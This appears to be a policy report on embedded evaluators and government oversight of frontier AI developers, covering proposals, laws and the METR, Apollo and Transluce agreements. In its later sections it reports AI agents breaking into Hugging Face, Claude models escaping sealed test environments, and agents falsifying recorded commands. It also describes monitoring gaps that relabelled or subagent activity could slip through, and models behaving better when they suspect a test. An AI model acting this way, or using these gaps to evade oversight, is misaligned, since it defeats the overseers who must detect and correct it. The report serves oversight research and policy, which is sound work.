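Leicht would keep the close access but have the overseers work for an independent testing organisation instead. A few of them would join a developer's internal messaging channels, sit in its cafeteria, look through its logs, investigate incidents and ask to speak to executives. They could not order the developer to do anything, but if they saw something dangerous, they would call a government official, who would decide what to do. Leicht leaves open who would pay, but he suggests government contracts, and perhaps turning some evaluators into federally funded research centres, which are private organisations that work mainly for the government.

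He prefers evaluators to officials partly because evaluators already have the skills and know the companies' staff. He expects a developer's channel would go quiet if a team from the National Security Agency (NSA) joined it. Several departments are also competing to control AI policy, and expertise built inside one could go to waste if another won. Outside evaluators could work for whichever department won.

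Leicht also argues that a private employer adds separation between the state and the company. That separation may be weak. An administration could learn much of what its own officials would have learned if evaluators answer the White House's questions by telephone, and it would face fewer rules about how it used the information.

His plan would begin without a law. The White House would tell companies what it wanted, and he expects them to comply because OpenAI and Anthropic would not endanger their planned share offerings by suing. Leicht calls this approach objectionable, but thinks it may be the only one available. The government has already done something similar. Thomas recounts that Commerce Department export controls forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and that the White House then put comparable pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal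 negotiations. The episode suggests that officials can stop a release quickly, but it doesn't show that they would do so for good reasons.

Evaluators are in short supply. Leicht thinks METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, comes closest to being a complete embedded evaluator, and that another organisation, Apollo Research, is getting there. Evaluators may also lack political trust. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some of them for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk, among other causes. An administration that distrusts the evaluators may not respond when they contact it.

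The agency may also receive a warning and do nothing, as the FAA did when its own audit office warned it about Southwest's used aircraft. Leicht's evaluators would have no more power than that office had, but they would at least have a government mandate, unlike the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit. Under those voluntary arrangements, the companies still set the terms, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

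### Inspectors from a rival power

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) makes the most intrusive proposal, Whole-Lab Inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would check that the other country's companies were keeping to an agreed limit on AI development. Without such checks, each country would suspect the other of secretly racing ahead.

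Inspectors would work alongside staff at offices and data centres, question them, and have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could direct AI systems to search this material for possible violations, but would not operate anything themselves. If a large training job looked like forbidden research, they would report it, and the governments would enforce the agreement. The plan does not specify who would pay, though the cost would be small compared with the price of a data centre.

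Companies and security agencies would object that this proposal hands trade secrets to a rival. AI Frontiers replies that states can steal those secrets anyway, through hacking, bribed employees and staff who change jobs. But a thief gets only some of the secrets, late and at some risk, while an inspector with read-only access to everything gets nearly all of them at once. Nuclear arms inspections are also only a loose precedent. American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads for decades without needing to learn how to build them, whereas an inspector who has to decide whether an AI experiment is forbidden must understand the experiment.

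AI Frontiers also suggests that inspectors could easily spot forbidden training runs, because companies already keep detailed logs. Large runs are probably hard to hide, but smaller experiments would be easier to disguise among permitted work, much as JPMorgan's reports hid its risky portfolio. To catch projects outside the inspected companies, the two countries would compare chip makers' sales records with declared computing power, and check satellite images and electricity use. The proposal depends on a political agreement that neither government has made, and its supporters present it as something to have ready if the politics change.

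### Licensed private verifiers

Other proposals would not place anyone permanently inside a developer. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from the nonprofit Fathom, promotes a model in which the government sets the safety results it wants and licenses independent verification organisations, which compete to check whether AI systems achieve them. Developers that choose to take part pay for the checks and receive a certificate that may help them in court. The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed a related idea called regulatory markets, and Dean Ball has argued for a version called private governance.

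LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, so a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that an insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money.

Fathom would separate the company that builds a system, the organisation that tests it and the body that sets the standard, but this does not address who pays the tester. ARI's proposal is better. Government examiners would work alone until an official certified that enough good private verifiers existed. Developers would at first choose a verifier to work alongside the government. Later they would choose one for each area of risk, and the government would assign a second. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, with a cap on how much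 of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer. Verifiers would rotate, and a marked difference between two assessments would prompt a review. The government would always carry out some of the examinations itself.

The Gujarat experiment supports much of this design, although ARI would still let each developer choose one of its verifiers.

Insurance against AI catastrophes is hard to price because insurers rely largely on past losses, and AI has no record of catastrophic ones. Policies also cap payouts, so an insurer has no financial reason to care how far a disaster exceeds the cap. But insurance could work alongside inspection. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who founded an institute to promote independent AI audits, told Fortune (2026) that insurers might push companies towards audits.

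### An industry body like FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's private regulator. Google's proposed body would review models for up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar proposal, which the White House was reviewing that month.

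Thomas gives the most detailed design. Frontier developers would have to join the body. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on its board by two or three, and a government agency would approve its rules and could write its own if the body failed to act. The body could pay its staff market salaries. A levy on the companies that supply computing power would fund it, so no single developer could threaten its budget. Its examiners would audit a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. The body could order extra testing or stricter monitoring, and the agency would handle large fines and suspensions.

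The body would not need to station anyone at a developer. The closest equivalent to a resident would be a "safety officer", an employee of the developer who might hold a licence from the body and could raise concerns with its board through a committee of officers from all the firms. The officer would know the company well but would still depend on it for a salary.

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose reputation suffered badly in 2008. They would keep AI companies' money out of setting standards but let it pay for shared testing tools. They also note that evaluators today see models only when a company allows it, release by release. They propose multi-year agreements that cover both funding and access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

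Thomas's levy partly addresses the objection about money. His board is a less complete answer, because independent members can drift towards the industry they govern, as critics have noticed at FINRA. Leicht reported that by September many observers expected the plan to fail or produce a weak body.

### Periodic audits

Audits would require the least change. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares the current situation to a law that made public companies publish accounts but provided no auditors. Developers publish safety plans, but nobody verifies that they follow them. An auditor could check this regularly, usually at the developer's expense. Brundage expects insurers, investors and businesses that buy AI systems to push for audits.

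Some auditing proposals come close to supervision. Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing* describes one in which auditors would assess whole organisations, monitor them continuously and disclose conflicts of interest. The remaining difference is that an auditor has no authority to delay a release. An audit can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, but it will have more trouble determining whether they were the right tests.

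The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Employer of the overseers | Who pays | What they see | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wills's supervisor | Government | Open | Reports, documents, meetings and staff | Delays, changes, loss of licence |
| Dedicated continuous supervision | Government | Developers, through fees | Whatever the company's safety staff rely on | The same as Wills's supervisor |
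| ARI's examiners | Government, perhaps with private verifiers later | Government; developers pay for verifiers | Models, safety practices and quarterly filings | Penalties, and emergency halts subject to a court |
| Leicht's evaluators | Independent organisations | Open | Logs, internal messages and executives | Nothing; they alert officials |
| Whole-Lab Inspection | US and Chinese governments | Open | Premises, messages, code and computing records | Nothing; governments enforce |
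| Licensed verifiers | Private organisations | Developers | What certification requires | Nothing; they can refuse a certificate |
| Thomas's industry body | The body itself | Levy on computing suppliers | A model's whole life, including internal use | Extra tests and monitoring |
| Periodic audits | Audit organisations | Usually the developer | What the contract allows | Nothing; they publish an opinion |

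### What the law allows in December 2026

No federal statute provides for placing an overseer inside an AI developer. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to create a framework in which companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or permits. In September, AI company leaders signed an accord at the White House that promises external auditors, but it is also voluntary.

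The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan put forward on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would audit the companies' risk management and report to federal overseers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The lawmakers' summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), lists audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, but no resident overseers. An auditor might still spend months at a company under such a law if the developer agreed.

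The bill's future is uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that Trahan is rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte, a Republican. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She published a summary on 19 November but had not published the full text a week later. The present Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced in the next one.

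Rival federal proposals rely on testing or emergency powers:

- The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the NSA access to models and information about their training for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a similar deadline in another framework, because it makes the rule only as strong as the testing agency's capacity.
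- Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers systems offered to outside customers and incidents outside structured testing. It might therefore miss a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill.
- Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October calls for continuous testing by government and independent experts, with guaranteed access for them. It comes closest to embedded oversight, but it is an outline, and MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* mentions no permanent posts.

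A separate bill, which the House Science Committee approved in June, would give CAISI a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). But none of the AI bills that had cleared committee by mid-September had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

States have gone further, mostly by requiring disclosure. California, New York and Illinois make developers publish safety frameworks and explain how they handle catastrophic risks, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom staff member. California's law, SB 53, in effect since January 2026, also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries give officials some information about models before release, but no right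 to work at the company. Illinois's publication and disclosure requirements do not create a resident inspector post either.

California also seems to have adopted the verifier model. LawAI reported that SB 813, which would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, failed in this year's session, but Leicht later wrote in September that California had joined the states using licensed verifiers the day before. Connecticut has a pilot scheme that allows up to five verifiers, whose certificates can help a company in court but don't fully protect it. Virginia is studying the idea. Verifiers visit as the certification requires, and a longer stay would depend on the developer's consent.

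New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department also supervises banks, so the office will have colleagues who know how to examine a firm continuously. But the act relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, and it does not provide for stationing officials at developers.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers in force. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If a risk is serious enough, the Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The accompanying code of practice also sets out when developers need independent assessments, according to Tech Policy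 Press. However, the experts evaluate a particular model, and the Act's provisions on these models do not create a permanent post at the company. Most of the duties apply to models that a developer places on the European market, so the AI Office has less power over systems that companies use only internally.

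## The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, although no law required it. Most of these embedded evaluators come from small nonprofits. They have no legal powers over the companies, so the terms each company accepts determine what they can see, whom they can question and what they can publish.

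### From the summer's breaches to the autumn's pledges

Before then, outside evaluators mostly tested models in a hurry, shortly before release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, companies often give them only 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model but got only four. Independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions.

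The breaches of summer 2026 happened at an earlier stage than such tests cover. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and had then entered outside organisations' systems, as Tom's Guide recounts.

OpenAI brought in METR to examine the Hugging Face breach. METR sent two employees and a contractor and took no payment, according to CNBC (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had more material than they could read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them,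 Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong or left out key details.

METR published its report on 26 August. Six days is too short to learn how a company normally works. METR's other assignments inside the two companies were somewhat longer. According to METR's list of projects, one of its employees spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks on OpenAI's.

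On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of advanced models and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Researchers had recently left Anthropic and warned publicly about the dangers of the technology. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a matching pledge the same day and promised the evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic uses this term to mean access to internal tools, documents and staff roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams.

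The White House accord of 29 September is a much weaker commitment. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (the company behind xAI's models) signed the one-page document, which President Trump called "morally binding". Each company agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on its safety practices. CNBC noted that the signatories left open who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see and to whom they would report. A company could probably keep this promise by hiring an accounting firm for a short review.

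### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

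Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages this. Such sharing lets METR learn things nobody has written down, such as an engineer's doubts about a test.

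Giving the six people company hardware also protects Anthropic. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached anything sensitive, but an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets will attract more capable attackers.

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged documents and details of its models' architecture (the design of the underlying network). The first two exclusions have little effect on METR's work. Withholding architectural details could matter, because some designs would let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make it harder to monitor. METR might still detect the effect by testing the model, but it would have to guess at the cause.

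METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions of information in "narrow, predefined categories", a phrase that Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) translates into Spanish. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

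Only METR has these terms so far. Anthropic is building a system with three tiers of access:

| Tier | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | SecureBio | One narrow question at a time | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | None named | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly dispute |
| Highest | METR | Close to an employee's | Much the same as in the middle tier |

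SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards, and is also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, since some information would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators therefore see the sensitive material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic thinks they need expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish. Independence rules out owning shares in the developer or relying on it for money. Expertise includes knowing how a test can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only because it is being trained or watched.

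Anthropic compares the arrangement with the resident examiners whom regulators place at the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work fairly well, but an OCC examiner works for the government, and a bank that dislikes the result can't end the examination. The examiner can also issue a matter requiring attention, while METR can only advise. Banks also get far larger teams. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer.

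Unlike bank examiners, who must keep their findings confidential, METR can publish its own while Anthropic can still correct a problem. This gives the company a reason to correct it.

### Accenture and the question of money

In September Anthropic chose a much larger organisation, the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as Anthropic intends. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

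According to early reports, the Accenture team had the same employee-like access that METR later received. By mid-October, however, Anthropic was describing its partnerships other than the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, which it justified by the importance and urgency of the work. It conceded that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, and said the money should eventually come from government or a pooled fund. The Gujarat experiment is a good reason for Anthropic to treat the arrangement as temporary.

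Accenture's partnership with Anthropic may be a larger problem than the fee. Since December 2025, the two have run a joint business group through which Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. If Faculty's evaluators reported that those tools were unsafe, they would damage a business their colleagues are trying to build. When NPR asked about this conflict of interest, Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention it.

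A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. The signatories have an interest in such a rule, because a strict version would exclude some of their large competitors. Their argument is still sound, and it would apply to any big consultancy that sells AI tools. But most of the alternatives are tiny. METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

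According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It relies on donations, and announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI do give it access to models and the computing power to run them, and METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. A donor-funded evaluator can withstand a dispute with one developer more easily than a paid contractor can, but it still cannot do its work if every developer denies it access.

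### The first report from inside Anthropic

METR published its first high-access assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November 2026. It concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development, which a test of a finished model could not measure. This bears on one of the gravest risks that researchers discuss, that AI systems could eventually build more powerful successors with little human involvement.

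METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

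The evidence is ambiguous and other experts cannot check whether it supports a different answer, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. They are still better off than a bank's depositors, who see neither the evidence nor the conclusion. Anthropic's stated reason is also credible, since a detailed account of how it speeds up its research would be useful to any rival.

The redaction rules look broader than those Anthropic announced three weeks earlier. METR states that for this assessment the company could redact "any non-public information", which covers almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. Anthropic may have negotiated separate terms for this assessment. If it applies the broader rule to later reports, the absence of a veto will matter less than it first appeared to.

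METR has also reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report, and published its comments on misalignment on 20 October and on automated research on 5 November. It had already been reviewing the company's risk reports for a year when the six people arrived.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October, before OpenAI had announced any evaluators, it fired three employees who worked on safety. The company said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it fired them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face breach.

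Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result. OpenAI disputed this account. It said that it was about to sign contracts with outside assessors and that working with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

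Both accounts could be partly right. An employee may break a confidentiality rule by helping an investigator, and a company with valuable secrets has to enforce such rules. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the three shared and what their managers had allowed, and neither is clear from the public statements.

Whoever is right, an engineer who has watched three colleagues leave will think carefully before telling an evaluator anything beyond the official answer. The rules for conversations between staff and evaluators became the most disputed part of the agreements that followed.

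### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has a defined task. It promised them access, as each assessment requires, to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models from different stages of training.

Apollo Research has the longest assignment. Six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), to study whether models try to undermine the safeguards on themselves or their successors. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish one report on training and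 another on the remaining questions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's staff will check the tests that OpenAI applies late in training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task intended. They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. A longer assessment of about eight weeks should follow in early 2027.

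METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this work is narrower than the survey METR proposed in October. The two have also agreed in principle on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

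Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. They will publish some of what they learn, but their work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The AI newsletter thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which suggests some independence, but improving a client's product is a different job from reporting on the client to the public.

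OpenAI controls much of Transluce's access. Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval in advance, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publicly report what OpenAI refused. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce may also approach directly.

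Apollo may speak to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts the team, it must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo may not publish something it learned from an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation.

If an engineer mentioned over lunch that a monitoring system had been off for a weekend, Apollo could check the logs and publish the gap if they showed one. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not publish what the engineer had said. This protects OpenAI against gossip and honest mistakes. But asking for confirmation also lets OpenAI learn what its employees have told the evaluators, which after the dismissals may be enough to keep the engineer quiet.

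OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce accepted a similar rule and also agreed not to publish anything about models OpenAI uses only internally. Several of the summer's worst incidents involved systems that the public could not use, so Transluce might have to leave out its most important findings. The board committee will receive the complete report, and Transluce can say publicly if redactions significantly affected its conclusions.

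Neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI, which supplies the computing power, equipment and temporary workspace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods.

### Whether this keeps Altman's promise

The evaluators do not claim to have employee-level access, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI announced the programme three days after Transluce published that statement. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all. She also objects that none of them can read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work.

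An evaluator might learn more from an engineer's message complaining about a test than from the official report on it. JPMorgan's formal reports, for example, had hidden its dangerous portfolio from examiners. Employees also help outsiders find questions they did not know to ask.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, criticises the company for setting different terms for each organisation and for having the final say on much of what they investigate. The three dismissed employees similarly complain that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to abandon quietly.

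A more basic objection is that, as thezvi notes, none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will examine a training run, a set of tests and the behaviour of certain models, and may do it very well, but a bank supervisor mainly judges whether the firm manages its risks competently. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers the company's practices as well as its models, so it comes closer to supervision.

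OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its spokesperson says assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can use the attestation process for things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, argues that the assessors will have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for checking its safety claims.

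This is a fair defence of the pilots as a first step. Evaluators who need to understand one training run may get little from reading thousands of messages about other projects, and the planned follow-up with Transluce suggests that OpenAI means to continue. But it is a poor defence of Altman's promise, which already specified the level of access. OpenAI now links the programme to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and four pilots easily meet the accord's standard.

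Legal pressure may also have shaped the terms. California sued OpenAI around the time of the announcement, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company facing such a lawsuit has a reason to control what its employees tell outsiders. But courts can order a company to hand over documents, which no evaluator can do.

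### Next to an FAA principal inspector

Unlike an FAA principal inspector, embedded evaluators work inside the company, but they have none of the inspector's legal powers.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | FAA principal inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary agreements, different for each | Federal law and regulations |
| Power to compel | None; the company encourages staff to share information | None; assessors can ask for more, and Transluce will report refusals | Airline must open its records and allow inspections, or risk its certificate |
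| Power to stop | None | None | Can withhold approvals and require changes to approved programmes |
| Duration | Since October 2026, with no reported end date | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | No fixed limit in federal law |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Reports from the assessors, subject to redactions | The FAA announces some penalties but keeps airlines' voluntary reports confidential |

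METR's staff at Anthropic, who have company laptops and willing colleagues, may well see more of the company's daily work than FAA inspectors saw of United's, despite the inspectors' legal rights. Inspectors have the advantage when a firm stops cooperating, because an airline that closes its files can lose its permission to fly, whereas an evaluator who loses access can only publish that fact.

An even larger difference is that an FAA principal who doubts a new maintenance programme can refuse to approve it, and the airline has to wait. If METR discovered that Anthropic was about to start a dangerous training run, it could warn the company's managers and then the public, but not stop the run. Leicht would have evaluators alert a government official in such a case, but neither company's agreement is known to require officials to respond.

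Legal power does little if the inspector won't use it, as happened at Southwest in 2007. An evaluator with METR's right to publish could have disclosed the airline's overdue inspections without a superior's approval, unless the airline had redacted them.

Short assignments also make it hard to confirm that a company has fixed what the evaluators found. Transluce will finish its first pilot in January, and its return depends on an agreement the two sides have not yet completed. METR is better placed at Anthropic because it can review successive risk reports and see whether the company has acted on its earlier criticisms.

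### Google, Meta and xAI

The other developers have promised less. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI signed the White House accord and so accepted its clause on an outside auditor or evaluator, but reports on the autumn's agreements mention no embedded team at any of them. xAI has given METR access to models and computing power for its research, a much smaller commitment than giving it an office.

California may eventually make outside checks more common. In September its governor signed two laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to CNBC. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom and helped draft the verifier provisions in the FRONTIER Act, expects companies to find it very difficult to settle the role of evaluators on their own. He still thinks the practice is worth having while the government's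 role remains unclear.

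## Information gaps and capture at an AI developer

METR's staff can access most of the systems that Anthropic's risk assessors use, while Transluce will see a handful of OpenAI's models and some of the tests on them. Whether either level of access is enough depends on what an overseer needs to know, who at the company already knows it, and what could keep it from reaching an outsider.

### What an overseer would need to see

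Six kinds of information matter most, and different people at the company hold each of them.

| What the overseer needs | Who holds it | How it could get lost by accident | How the company could hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs, and the copies of a model saved along the way | Research teams | Nobody tests the intermediate copies | Offer only the finished model |
| Use of unreleased models inside the company | Engineers, and the team that monitors their AI agents | Monitoring software mislabels some activity | Quote a coverage figure that leaves out a risky kind of work |
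| Incident logs | Security and monitoring staff | Records stop when a machine restarts | Class a breach as a fault in a test |
| Risk reviews | The risk assessment team | Reviewers rely on colleagues' impressions | Share the conclusion without the evidence |
| Release decisions | Senior executives and the board | Minutes leave out the arguments | Send the papers through lawyers and claim privilege |
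| Staff concerns | Individual employees | Nobody writes them down | Choose who may speak to evaluators |

Evaluators need the intermediate copies of a model, called checkpoints, because the finished model may show no trace of behaviour that was visible earlier in training. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, give the example of OpenAI's o3 model. During one stage of training, the rate at which it wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, so a good result from the finished version could overstate how well it normally behaves.

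The research teams may also be wrong about their own runs. Anthropic reported that a configuration error had let a model's written reasoning affect its rewards in 8 percent of training episodes. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, regardless of what it does. If an overseer had asked whether the company rewarded models for their reasoning before the error was found, staff might well have honestly but mistakenly said no.

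Customers, researchers and journalists find faults in released products, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a model used only inside the company generates no such signals. The company's own monitoring can also miss activity. When a METR employee tested part of Anthropic's monitoring system in March 2026, the software checked only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity, so the software no longer checked it. The software also missed subagents, which an agent starts to do part of a job. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

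OpenAI had reported that its monitors missed less than 0.1 percent of internal agent traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The share of traffic was probably the wrong measure, because a small amount of unmonitored work can include the most dangerous work. JPMorgan's reports similarly misled examiners by combining a risky portfolio with safe ones.

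A mechanic may falsify the records an FAA inspector reads, but at an AI developer the agents being inspected can also distort the incident logs. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, they estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, mostly because machines had reset or runs had ended early. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used tricks that made the recorded commands differ from what they had done. In October, METR warned in its *Updates* that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as any other critical security system.

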